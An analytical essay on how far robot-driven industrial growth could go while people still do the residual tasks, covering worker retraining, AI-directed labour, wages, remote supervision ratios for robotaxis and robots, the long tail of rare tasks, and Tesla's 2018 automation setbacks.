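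Binder accepts that fitting out a building is finer and more variable work than putting up its frame, and groups it with maintenance. Contractors can move some fit-out work into factories. Data centre builders, for instance, already buy complete power rooms that arrive wired and tested. They still have to connect each room on site, but that takes much less time than wiring it there.

### Maintenance, and the tasks likely to remain

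Maintenance is a small share of the work but is hard to automate. Breakdowns vary, and a repairer has to work around whatever is in the way. The machine may be decades old, with bolts that only a human arm can reach. An AI could diagnose many faults from sensor data and a camera, and Binder expects this to remove much of the difficulty. A robot would still have to reach the fault and fix it, sometimes by touch alone.

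Redesign can also make repairs easier to automate. Airlines often replace a faulty unit and send it to a workshop, where technicians have room and the right tools. If a loop built all its machines with replaceable modules, robots would mostly have to swap modules. Older equipment would remain a problem until the loop replaced it, but a loop that doubles every year soon has much more new equipment than old.

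The need for maintenance depends on how many machines are in use, including those built in earlier years. It would therefore keep growing if production of new machines levelled off while the number in use still rose, as in the magnet shortage example.

The work that uses the most labour is only partly the work that is hardest to automate. The largest share of manual work is in factories, where automation is easiest, particularly when a plant makes large numbers of identical parts. Construction, small-batch production, installation and repair are harder to automate because the task is slightly different each time. Construction is the most worrying case because it has the most jobs in the growing loop and its output per worker has fallen over the past decade. However, that decline came before capable general-purpose robots, so it is little evidence of what such robots could do.

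Binder's shares give a rough idea of how far each step of automation would let output grow. The estimates assume that every worker already in the loop could switch to the remaining tasks, and that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task. If people still did all the manual work, output could triple before the loop ran short of workers. Automating the factory part would raise the limit to about six times today's output, or 2.6 doublings. If robots could also do the field work, leaving people only installation, maintenance and repair, the limit would rise to about 17 times today's output, or just over four doublings.

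## People filling the tasks that robots cannot do

These limits on output depend on the assumption that anyone replaced by a robot can take one of the remaining jobs. Binder's main reply to the bottleneck argument, that output can grow 20-fold if people must still do one task in 20, depends on the same assumption. For example, if five people do each of 20 tasks, automating 19 tasks frees 95 people to join the five on the last one.

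The argument works only if the released workers can learn the last task, will accept the job, and can get to the work. It also requires the amount of that work per unit of output to stay the same. If that amount rose by 10 percent with each doubling of output, the loop would run short of workers after growing 14-fold, whereas if it fell by 10 percent, the loop could grow 34-fold. The amount could fall as engineers design new plants for robots to maintain, or rise as the loop shifts toward construction and machinery.

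### The size of the worker pool

American manufacturing, construction and mining employed about 21.5 million people in 2025, going by Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll data, and other employers had about 138 million. If robots did 95 percent of the industrial work, 1.1 million people could do the rest at today's output, leaving 20.4 million free to move. The headroom is then:

headroom = (remaining jobs + workers who move into them) / remaining jobs

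The last column adds a tenth of the people who now work outside industry.

| Released industrial workers who move | Headroom | Doublings | Headroom with a tenth of other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 4.3 | 33 |
| Half | 10.5 | 3.4 | 23 |
| A tenth | 2.9 | 1.5 | 16 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 14 |

The loop loses less than one doubling if only half the released workers move, and nearly three if only a tenth do. In the second case, recruits from outside industry could make up most of the loss. AI that can run a factory can also do a lot of office work, so many office workers may be looking for jobs.

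Low mobility also leaves engineers less time to automate the last tasks, and Binder expects them to do so before output reaches the limit. Binder projects that electricity will double in four years and then again in two more. If total output did the same and then doubled every 1.2 years, it would take almost nine years to grow 20-fold but only about five to grow 2.9-fold.

The calculation is less reassuring for a single trade. Suppose robots learn to do everything in construction except the work of electrical contractors, who employ 1.1 million of the industry's 8.3 million workers. If all the other workers could become electricians, construction could expand 7.5-fold. If half could, it could expand 4.3-fold, and if a tenth could, only 1.7-fold, which is less than a doubling.

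Work that must be done on site can require more people than its total hours suggest. A site that employs 100 people may need a person for only 1 percent of its work, the equivalent of one full-time job. But if that work can come up at any hour, someone always has to be there, and covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. This reduces the site's headroom from 100 to about 24. Larger sites would reduce this waste, as would remote operation if the work doesn't require a person's own hands.

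In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people a mostly robotic economy would need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large population of AI systems with only thousands of people helping. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs that need people are so scattered. Even 30 million would be less than 1 percent of the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion, so Lee's figure would not greatly hinder the start of an industrial expansion, provided that people are willing to live near the mines and power lines.

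### People directed by AI

Released workers might not need to master a new trade if an AI could tell them what to do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this AI-directed human labour and expect it to be the first stage of rapid industrial growth. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch them work, advise them in real time and use what it learned to improve the whole factory. It could also coordinate many people on a large project, changing the plan as the work went on. This requires better AI but not better robots, so it could start before full automation.

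Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the increase | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3-fold | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | None given; office workers would switch to manual work |

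The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10. They also mention that American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, but pay varies by region and employer as well as by skill.

The twofold estimate for individual workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs and assumes that productivity follows a normal distribution. A commenter on the forum version of the Forethought note objects that the best workers may be many times better than average. In a study cited in the note's footnotes, workers three standard deviations above the median are 25 times as productive as the median worker, which supports the objection. If AI could bring everyone up to that level, the twofold estimate would be much too low. But a worker on a line that moves at a fixed speed can't produce twice as much, however good the AI's advice is.

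The threefold gain from better management is less certain, because successful firms often have better equipment and workers as well as better managers. Coaching cannot supply better equipment, and the first factor already includes the gain from better workers. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for the difference in equipment by comparing average firms with firms two standard deviations above the mean, whereas they use three for workers.

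We can't simply multiply Binder's 20-fold limit by their estimate, because some of the extra manual workers are the same people Binder moves to the last task. The other two factors could add up to sixfold. For a single task, such as connecting cables inside a cabinet, much of the management gain would also disappear. If coaching doubled what each person could do, the limit would rise from 20-fold to 40-fold.

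AI advice may help weaker workers catch up. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that small-scale studies mostly find the largest gains among less skilled workers. But data on the whole economy show larger benefits for higher-skilled and better-paid workers, possibly because they are more likely to adopt AI. An employer could avoid that difference in adoption by giving every worker a headset, though workers might still ignore the advice.

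The researcher Carl Shulman described a faster version of this stage on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He suggested that physical hand motions might be about 10 percent of the work people do. Most people in rich countries work in offices, and even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things or deciding what to change. If AI took over the thinking, a rich country could have about ten times as many hands for manual work. Shulman expected larger gains in poorer countries, where AI coaching could make someone on very low wages as productive as a skilled worker elsewhere. Raising typical productivity around the world toward rich-country levels could increase output five- to tenfold, although he noted that this ignores the time needed to build tools for all these workers.

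The 10 percent figure was a rough guess, and it probably overstates how many hands are free, because nobody else can use an electrician's hands while the electrician walks to the next panel or waits for a part. By Binder's breakdown, which counts whole tasks, the loop's own workers would allow only a threefold expansion. A tenfold expansion would require many people from other parts of the economy.

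In Shulman's scenario, people would do these tasks only briefly. Judging by the weight of the cars it makes now, a converted car industry could produce about a billion human-sized robots a year, and within a year the robots could do more physical work than all humans combined. Denain and Rivière's most optimistic range is far lower, at 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At that rate, people would have to keep doing the tasks that robots cannot do for years.

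People may also dislike the work. Lee thinks a society of people following instructions through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace them, but hopes they would refuse to live that way. Davidson and Hadshar warn that producing the extra output could reduce people's freedom. Higher pay might persuade enough people to accept such jobs, especially if their old ones had disappeared.

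### How quickly people retrain

American shipyards in the Second World War are an encouraging precedent. Their workforce roughly doubled every year, from fewer than 200,000 people in 1940 to more than 1.5 million in 1943. Most of the recruits had never built a ship. The yards divided the work into narrow jobs that a newcomer could learn in weeks, and they assembled ships from large prefabricated sections. The average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, fell from about eight months to about six weeks. New equipment accounted for part of this improvement. Some of the hulls cracked, partly because of brittle steel.

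The yards could train people quickly because they built the same design again and again. In a replication loop, robots would probably take over that kind of repetitive work first, leaving people with more varied jobs, such as repairs. An AI could talk a beginner through a repair, an advantage wartime foremen didn't have, but the beginner would still need enough skill to loosen a seized bolt without breaking it.

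The present shortage of electricians shows what happens when demand rises faster than workers can be trained. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that American contractors who wire data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November, while contractors who work on houses lost 27,800. The net gain of 52,800 is about 1 percent of the 5.2 million people on specialist contractors' payrolls, far below the 100 percent a year that a self-replication loop might need.

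Employers have offered more to attract workers. In the first quarter of 2026, pay at non-residential electrical contractors was 6.7 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 percent at residential ones. Data centre developers also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing to bring in workers from other parts of the country. In Abilene, Texas, data centres offer electricians at least triple what one local contractor can pay, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Even so, 3.4 percent of American construction jobs were vacant at the end of September, up from 2.4 percent a year earlier, according to official figures cited in 东方财富网's *掀起技工争夺战！得州数据中心以数倍薪酬“虹吸”电工等建筑工人* (2026).

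High pay can therefore draw in skilled workers within months, but training more of them takes longer. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors and Meta set up a $115 million academy for construction workers in June, but data centre developers in a hurry prefer to hire trained workers away from other firms, according to 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026).

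The number of instructors can also limit growth. If training takes four years and demand doubles every year, the trade needs 16 times as many workers by the time the first apprentices qualify, so each experienced worker would have to train 15 apprentices at once. An AI instructor could remove this limit, since the same system can teach any number of people, and might shorten the training too. Today's shortage doesn't show how quickly a trade could grow with AI instructors. It also comes while most people have jobs, whereas widespread automation could leave millions looking for a new trade.

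Chip plants are even harder to staff, because much of the skill applies to a single machine. Lee points out that thousands of people in Taiwan each have specific knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Somebody with that knowledge also has to be available on the night shift. A million released car workers would be little help unless an AI had learned the settings from these technicians.

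### What the remaining work would pay

Whether pay rises or falls depends on how scarce people are compared with machines. The table uses the earlier model in which robots do 95 percent of tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and every worker can do the remaining tasks. It assumes employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output. Output and pay are multiples of their levels before automation.

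| Machinery per worker | Output per worker | Workers' share of income | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 19 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 87 | 22% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 294 | 73% | 216 |

With 10 units of machinery per worker, pay falls by about 70 percent even though output has risen 11-fold. All the workers now share a twentieth of the tasks, and the machines don't yet produce enough to create sufficient demand for their work. As machinery accumulates, the human tasks become scarce relative to the automated ones. Between the first row and the third, a 10-fold increase in machinery raises pay about 65-fold.

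Barriers to retraining change who benefits from automation, and can raise total wages even though they reduce output. Suppose only a tenth of workers can do the remaining tasks and the rest earn nothing. With the same total amount of machinery as in the table's first row, each employed worker earns 19 times the original wage. Output is about a fifth lower than if everyone could do the tasks, but total labour income is nearly twice its level before automation, instead of 0.3 times. Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether pay for physical work would rise if many more people started doing it, and suggest that having AI direct workers might make wages more equal.

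Other work suggests that wages could change direction during automation. In a lecture published as *the economics of transformative ai*, Korinek expects wages to rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse. The show notes of the podcast Justified Posteriors describe a model by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu in which wage growth can reverse after AI has automated about a third of intelligence tasks. In both accounts pay rises first and falls later, while in the table it falls first, because the table holds the share of automated tasks at 95 percent and adds machinery. If robots then learned the last 5 percent of tasks, pay would collapse there too, because no employer would pay a person much more than it costs to have a robot do the same job.

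High pay for the remaining tasks gives firms a reason to automate them sooner. At a wage of $30 an hour, Binder's $30,000 robot recovers its price in six weeks. If the wage tripled, a specialised $90,000 robot would pay for itself just as quickly. The reward for inventing such a robot would also grow. The 1.1 million industrial workers in the earlier example together earn about $75 billion a year at $70,000 each, and would earn $750 billion at ten times that wage. Davidson and Hadshar expect demand for scarce physical labour to drive robot development in this way.

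History suggests that labour shortages speed up the adoption of existing machines more reliably than they produce new ones. After the United States ended a programme that brought in Mexican farm workers in 1964, California farms that grew tomatoes for processing switched almost entirely to mechanical harvesters within about five years. Engineers had already built the harvester, and plant breeders had developed a tomato tough enough for it. Growers of more delicate crops, such as strawberries, had no such machine and continued to pick by hand.

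When immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013, firms had no ready substitute for the lost workers. The affected American counties built fewer homes, and prices of new homes rose by 12 to 17 percent within three years, according to research by the accounting firm KPMG that Osmonbekov cites. Construction wages did not rise, so firms didn't gain the extra incentive to automate that Davidson and Hadshar's argument relies on.

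Wages may understate how much a firm would pay to automate a scarce task. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, says labour costs are minor for data centre developers compared with the income from opening sooner. The same would be true of a robot factory waiting for an electrician, because it would lose a week of output for each week of delay.

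## Remote operation and the number of robots one person can supervise

An electrician who could work through a robot would not have to travel to the factory, or even live in the same country. Remote operation can also let one person keep several robots working, and the number depends on how much the robots can do alone.

In the most demanding form of remote operation, a person steers every movement. In a 2025 demonstration for the Wall Street Journal, an operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of NEO, a humanoid home robot made by 1X. Other robots control their own movements and need a person only for directions. In 2019, operators in Colombia guided Kiwibot's delivery robots in Berkeley, California, by sending them a new waypoint every five to ten seconds. Each operator could handle up to three robots.

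Remote staff at most robotaxi companies help a car only when it sends a request. When a car from the developer Motional meets an unusual obstacle, it stops and sends its proposed plan to a remote agent. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row, and the car's software determines whether the manoeuvre is safe. Tesla also lets its staff steer a stuck car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and can take cars out of service when there are too few agents to help them.

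Metzger and colleagues expect lunar industry to pass through similar stages. People on Earth or at a lunar outpost control the first machines, closely supervise the fourth generation and loosely supervise the fifth. The sixth generation is almost fully autonomous.

### One operator for each robot

When each robot needs its own remote operator, labour moves to another place but isn't multiplied. A loop that replaced all its workers with remotely steered robots would need as many people as before, and might need more if the robots worked more slowly. In the demonstration, NEO took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. If a person could do that in 30 seconds, the remote operator used about ten times as much labour.

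Remote steering can still get more work out of each machine, because a fresh operator can take over in seconds at the end of a shift. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless mine trucks ran about 700 hours more in 2016 than a truck with a driver. But if each operator runs only one machine at a time, every extra machine hour requires an extra operator hour.

Remote operation also lets a loop use distant workers. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. Lee gives the example of a Chilean mine where the last 1 percent of the work needs a person. That person could be anywhere, as long as a robot at the mine could physically do the job.

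Sharing operators between sites also saves labour. In the earlier example of a site with 100 workers, people had to do only 1 percent of the work, but covering every hour of the week took 4.2 of them. A hundred such sites would need 420 on-site staff. The work adds up to 100 full-time jobs, so a shared remote team that was busy 80 percent of the time could do it with 125 people. That would raise the headroom from about 24 to 80.

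### The supervision ratio

The *supervision ratio* is the number of robots that one human operator can keep working. Suppose each robot needs help *r* times an hour and each request takes *h* hours of an operator's time, including the time needed to understand the problem. Each robot then uses *rh* hours of operator time per hour, so one operator can serve at most:

N = 1/(rh)

If a robot needs three minutes of help every two hours, *r* is 0.5, *h* is 0.05 and *N* is 40. An employer who wanted operators busy only 80 percent of the time would give each one 32 robots.

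An operator needs spare time because requests come irregularly. Suppose a burst of requests leaves half an hour of work waiting. If new requests take up 80 percent of the operator's time, 12 minutes of each hour are free for the backlog, and clearing it takes two and a half hours. At 95 percent, only three minutes are free, and clearing it takes ten hours, during which another burst is likely to add to it.

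The table shows results from a standard queueing model with one operator. Each robot needs help at random times, on average once every two hours of work, and the help takes three minutes on average.

| Robots assigned | Time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% | 2 minutes | 19 |
| 32 | 74% | 6 minutes | 30 |
| 40 | 88% | 13 minutes | 35 |
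| 50 | 98% | 30 minutes | 39 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 57 minutes | 40 |

With 32 robots, the operator is busy slightly less than 80 percent of the time because waiting robots make no new requests. Going from 50 robots to 60 raises the average number working at once by less than one and nearly doubles the wait.

Robots therefore still have to wait when one operator supervises 32 of them. If ten operators share 320 robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute, because a robot waits only when all ten are busy. Waymo and Tesla both assign requests from a shared queue.

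These calculations treat the robots as independent. On a production line, one stopped robot may stop all the others. If 32 robots in a line each need help once per two hours of work, the line stops after an average of 3.75 minutes of running. If each fix takes three minutes, the line runs only 56 percent of the time, even when help starts immediately. Factories can reduce the lost time by keeping a stock of parts between stations, so that the rest of the line can keep working. A supervision ratio measured on taxis may therefore overstate how many factory robots one person can supervise.

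### When many robots need help at once

The formula uses an average, so it is unreliable when one event affects many robots. If all 320 robots asked for help at the same time, the ten operators would need 96 minutes to answer them, even with no further requests.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the system coped for the first few hours, until requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes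 later.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area. Some cars stopped repeatedly, and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that crews or emergency workers had to move the car in at least 63 cases, and that a stalled car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

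Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that agents may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

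When many robots need help for the same reason, one fix can help them all. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which informs all its cars there and reduces their requests for help. A factory could do the same if a new batch of parts made every robot on a line request help. The alternative is to employ enough operators for the worst hour. If demand for help tripled at such times, each operator could cover only about 11 robots instead of 32. For a factory whose robots can stop safely, losing a few days of output a year would usually cost less than employing the extra operators.

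### Current ratios

The best public figures come from robotaxis. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent (Waymo 2026). This ratio includes cars that were parked or charging. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If the moving cars averaged 15 miles an hour, about 23 were moving for each agent on duty.

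Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes at least 294 employees working 40 hours a week, so there were only about ten cars per employed agent. However, a taxi that ran around the clock would also need more than four drivers. Measuring how much labour remote operation saves requires comparing hours of supervision with hours of driving, so 23 is the most useful of the three figures.

The figures may also be out of date. Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), but without a newer count of agents, we can't tell whether the ratio has risen.

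The chief technology officer of the Chinese company Pony AI said on its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that it was on track to have 30 vehicles per remote assistant by the end of that year. The fleet had just over 900 vehicles at the time of this forecast. According to a comparison quoted by Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and later relaxed the rule. Part of any rise in the number of vehicles per operator in China may therefore be due to looser rules rather than better robots.

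These ratios don't show how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward Markey's office, says the office asked seven American companies for that figure and all refused to give it. With 23 moving cars per agent, though, each car can use at most 2.6 minutes of an agent's time per hour on average. The true figure is probably much lower, because agents are not always busy and each exchange typically lasts only seconds.

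Robots that handle objects resemble factory robots more closely, but there is less evidence about them. The Japanese company Telexistence has robots that restock drinks in convenience stores. In 2025, operators in Manila each watched about 50 of them and put on a headset to take over when a robot dropped a can. That ratio is high, but the job is narrow and repetitive. 1X planned to have its staff take over its NEO robots for chores they had not yet learned, which requires one operator per robot for as long as the chore lasts.

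Driverless mine trucks have the advantage of private roads and fixed routes. Rio Tinto supervises its trucks in the Pilbara region from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. A count of trucks per controller would be hard to compare with Waymo's ratio, since mine controllers may also coordinate excavators and vehicles with drivers. It would also leave out the crews who refuel and repair the trucks. Waymo likewise describes its agents as a small part of its fleet's support staff, which also includes mechanics, cleaners and electricians. In a replication loop, any of these jobs that robots didn't do would count as residual tasks.

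### Delay, bandwidth, touch and skill

How much a delay matters depends on what the operator controls. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 30 miles an hour travels four metres. But if the car drives itself and the operator only tells it whether a road is closed, a quarter of a second hardly matters. Aurora's driverless trucks can pull off the road safely even if the operator never answers (Aurora, 2026).

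Better networks can shorten these delays but not eliminate them. Light in an optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to travel halfway around the world, and a radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. An operator on Earth who moves a lunar robot's arm therefore sees the result at least 2.6 seconds later. Operators usually cope with such delays by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and making the next. This works for placing a block but is too slow for catching a part that slips.

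Touch is even more sensitive to delay. Devices that let an operator feel a robot's grip typically update the force about a thousand times a second. If the force arrives late, the operator pushes too hard and then overcorrects, and the arm can start to shake. A robot can avoid this by controlling its grip locally while the person decides what to pick up. But most grippers sense very little, whereas a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors. People with numbed fingertips can still handle objects by sight, though more clumsily, so poor touch probably slows most remote work rather than preventing it. Work that nobody can see, such as connecting a plug behind a panel, is harder.

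Bandwidth limits one-to-one operation more than occasional help. Suppose each robot sends 10 megabits of video per second while a person is watching. A site with 1,000 robots would need a link of 10 gigabits per second if people steered them all at once. At a supervision ratio of 40, only about 25 robots would need help at once, and the load would fall to 250 megabits per second. A link sized for that load could become overloaded if many robots needed help at the same time.

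Operators also need training. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. At Waymo, agents need a separate certificate for each kind of request, and only a specialised American team handles collisions. Specialisation lengthens queues because operators who each know a different kind of machine can't help one another, so the robots wait as though each operator were working alone. A replication loop has far more kinds of machine than a taxi company, so its operators might need an AI to explain each machine.

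Human help can also introduce mistakes. The report from Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, even though Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe advice.

### From the supervision ratio to the residual share

The residual share is the fraction of the original labour per unit of output that still has to be human. If robots do all the work at human speed and each operator supervises *N* of them, the residual share is 1/*N*. At 32 robots per operator, it is about 3 percent, and output can grow 32-fold before the loop runs out of operators. If the robots work at half human speed, twice as many need supervision for the same output, so output can grow only 16-fold. Running the robots all night does not change the residual share, because operators have to work at night too.

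Supervision comes on top of the tasks that people still do by hand. If people do 5 percent of the work directly and supervise robots that do the other 95 percent, the residual share is 0.05 + 0.95/*N*. The figures in the table apply if any worker can do either job and robots work at human speed.

| Robots per operator | Headroom if robots do all the direct work | Headroom if people do 5% by hand |
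|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 |

Binder's 20-fold expansion with one task in 20 left for people assumes that the robots doing the other 19 need almost no supervision. If each operator supervises 32 robots, the expansion falls short of 20-fold by about two-thirds of a doubling, and if each supervises only three, it falls short by almost three doublings. Once each operator can supervise about 100 robots, automating the remaining manual work adds much more room for expansion than raising that number further.

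Some requests for help also turn into manual work. About 4 percent of Waymo's long stops during the blackout ended with someone coming to move the car. The share would probably be lower on a normal day, but a robot that has fallen over or broken a wrist needs physical help.

### Using operators' recordings to reduce requests

Each time a person helps a robot, the company can record what the robot's sensors detected, what the person did and whether it worked. Engineers can train the robot's control software to imitate the successful attempts, which is also how many robots first learn to handle objects. Motional uses agent-reviewed routes as training data to try to reduce future requests for help. Having one person operate each robot can therefore be worthwhile even though it saves no labour at first. By steering robots through a new task, a few thousand people might teach millions of machines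 to do it.

Public evidence that this lowers *r* is weak, at least on how fast *r* falls. In its reply to Markey, Waymo wrote that improvements in its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no number. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. These percentages are consistent with total requests falling by a factor of about nine, if all other kinds of request stayed as common as before. They are also consistent with the total barely changing, if other kinds became about nine times as common, perhaps because the cars were driving in harder places.

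The gain may also be smaller than a lower *r* would imply. Robots are likely to learn the easy cases first, so the remaining requests may take longer to resolve. If robots request help a quarter as often but each request takes twice as long, an operator can supervise only twice as many robots. Robots also have few recordings of rare failures to learn from.

A loop that doubles every year with a fixed number of operators has to halve *rh* every year. More robots produce more recordings, which help lower *rh*, but perhaps not fast enough. Suppose each doubling of the fleet's total experience cuts operator time per robot by 20 percent, a typical rate of improvement for manufacturing costs. If the fleet doubles yearly, its total experience roughly doubles yearly too, so the loop needs about 1.6 times as many operators each year. After five years it has 32 times as many robots and needs more than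 ten times as many operators.

A remote operator perceives only what the robot's sensors transmit and can act only through its motors. If a person can do a job this way, the robot's body is good enough for it, and only the control still needs to be automated. An AI that matched the operator's judgement and reaction speed could take over the job with no change to the robot, whether or not it had learned from recordings, and companies could run as many copies of it as their chips allowed.

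## Rare tasks and the cost of the last percent of automation

Once robots can do the common jobs, the work left for people is mostly unusual jobs. There are many kinds of these, and each accounts for so little of the work that automating it barely reduces the share people still do.

### A million kinds of task

A simple model shows how quickly the effort can grow. Suppose a replication loop involves a million types of task, where the second most common type takes half as much labour as the most common, the third takes a third as much, and so on. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, but nobody has shown that industrial tasks do, so the figures are only illustrative.

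The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*k* is about ln *k* + 0.58, so the commonest *k* types cover this share of the work:

share = (ln k + 0.58) / (ln 1,000,000 + 0.58)

| Share of work automated | Task types robots must master | Extra types for the next percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1,000 | 155 |
| 80% | 56,000 | 8,700 |
| 90% | 240,000 | 37,000 |
| 95% | 490,000 | 75,000 |
| 99% | 870,000 | 130,000 |

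The thousand most common types of task make up about half of all work, while the last 5 percent of the work contains more than half of the types. If every type cost the same to automate, going from 99 to 100 percent automation would cost more than 800 times as much as going from 52 to 53 percent.

Automating a rare task also saves little money. If the 21.5 million people in American manufacturing, construction and mining divided their work in this way, the most common type of task would occupy about 1.5 million of them and the rarest only one or two. At $70,000 a worker, automating the rarest type would save about $100,000 a year. A firm that spent $1 million developing a robot for it would need ten years to recover the money.

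### One failure in a thousand

Robots also create work for people when they fail at tasks they can usually do. Suppose a product takes 1,000 operations and each one succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Each product then has one failure on average, and only 37 percent have none. Raising the success rate to 99.99 percent increases that share to 90 percent.

If each operation takes 30 seconds and a person needs five minutes to correct a failure, each product takes a little over eight hours of robot time and five minutes of human time. The residual human share of the time is therefore about 1 percent, even though robots can do every operation.

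Binder considers a success rate of 99.9 percent good enough if an AI can recognise a failure and direct the robots to correct it. If the AI dealt with nine failures in ten, people would spend only 30 seconds per product. But some failures are hard to notice. Although a camera can spot a dropped screw, a gear with a hairline crack may pass inspection and fail months later inside a finished robot, when the repair will take much longer than five minutes.

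### Learning across tasks

The assumption that every type of task costs the same to automate fits older industrial robots, which engineers had to program separately for each job. A more general system that has learned to tighten one kind of bolt may need very little practice with another. If each skill covered 100 related types of task, robots would need about 4,900 skills, instead of 490,000, to do 95 percent of the work.

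Robots would still need almost 80 percent more skills to get from 95 to 99 percent automation. Learning across tasks makes the last few percent easier relative to the rest only if rare tasks resemble common ones, and some tasks are rare because they are unlike other tasks.

Binder describes one encouraging case, a set of household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in 2025 and judged beyond the robots of the time. Within a few months, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated robots doing most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson then posted a harder set, which robots had not completed when Binder wrote in July 2026.

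Self-driving cars offer a longer record. The project that became Waymo started at Google in 2009 and first offered a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, in the Phoenix area. In 2025 Waymo served the public in about five metropolitan areas. By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it added that coverage within a week in October.

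Waymo took 11 years to reach its first city and less than one to reach the most recent nine. Expansion would probably not have sped up so much if each city had required as much effort as the first. But Waymo also had far more cars and money by 2026, so the number of cities overstates how much better the software has become at generalising. Binder notes that the company still has to map each new city and adapt its software.

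A robotaxi service can also expand to more cities without needing less help in each. Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, a problem that arises once in a million rides comes up about three times every two months in California alone. As the service grows, engineers see more examples of each rare problem, but remote agents also have more of them to handle.

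Waymo's expansion is good evidence that a robot can use a skill in new places. It is weaker evidence that a robot able to load a machine tool could soon learn to repair one, because driving is a single job that always uses the same kind of body.

### Tesla's retreat from automation

In 2017 and 2018 Tesla tried to automate production of its Model 3 to an unusual degree, and output fell far behind schedule. For months, the battery module line alone limited how many cars the company could make. In a May 2018 letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) said it had made a mistake by adding "too much automation too quickly". The company brought back manual or semi-automated work on parts of the battery module line, in part of the system that moved materials, and at two steps of final assembly.

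Tesla used a camera-guided machine to place fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), chief executive Elon Musk said that the machine often failed to pick up the soft mats or put them in the wrong place, and that the line kept breaking down. The maintenance engineers needed to keep it running cost far more than workers placing the mats by hand would have. Tesla then tested a car without the mats, found the cabin no noisier, and concluded that the mats were unnecessary.

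Final assembly had a different problem, which Tesla (2018) explained in its August letter. The main line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the cars, and they broke down too often. If 300 lifters each worked 99.9 percent of the time and any breakdown stopped the line, the line would run only 74 percent of the time. Tesla quickly built a second line, modelled on the one for its older cars, and reported roughly the same cost and quality. Weekly Model 3 output rose from about 2,270 in April to about 5,000 in July.

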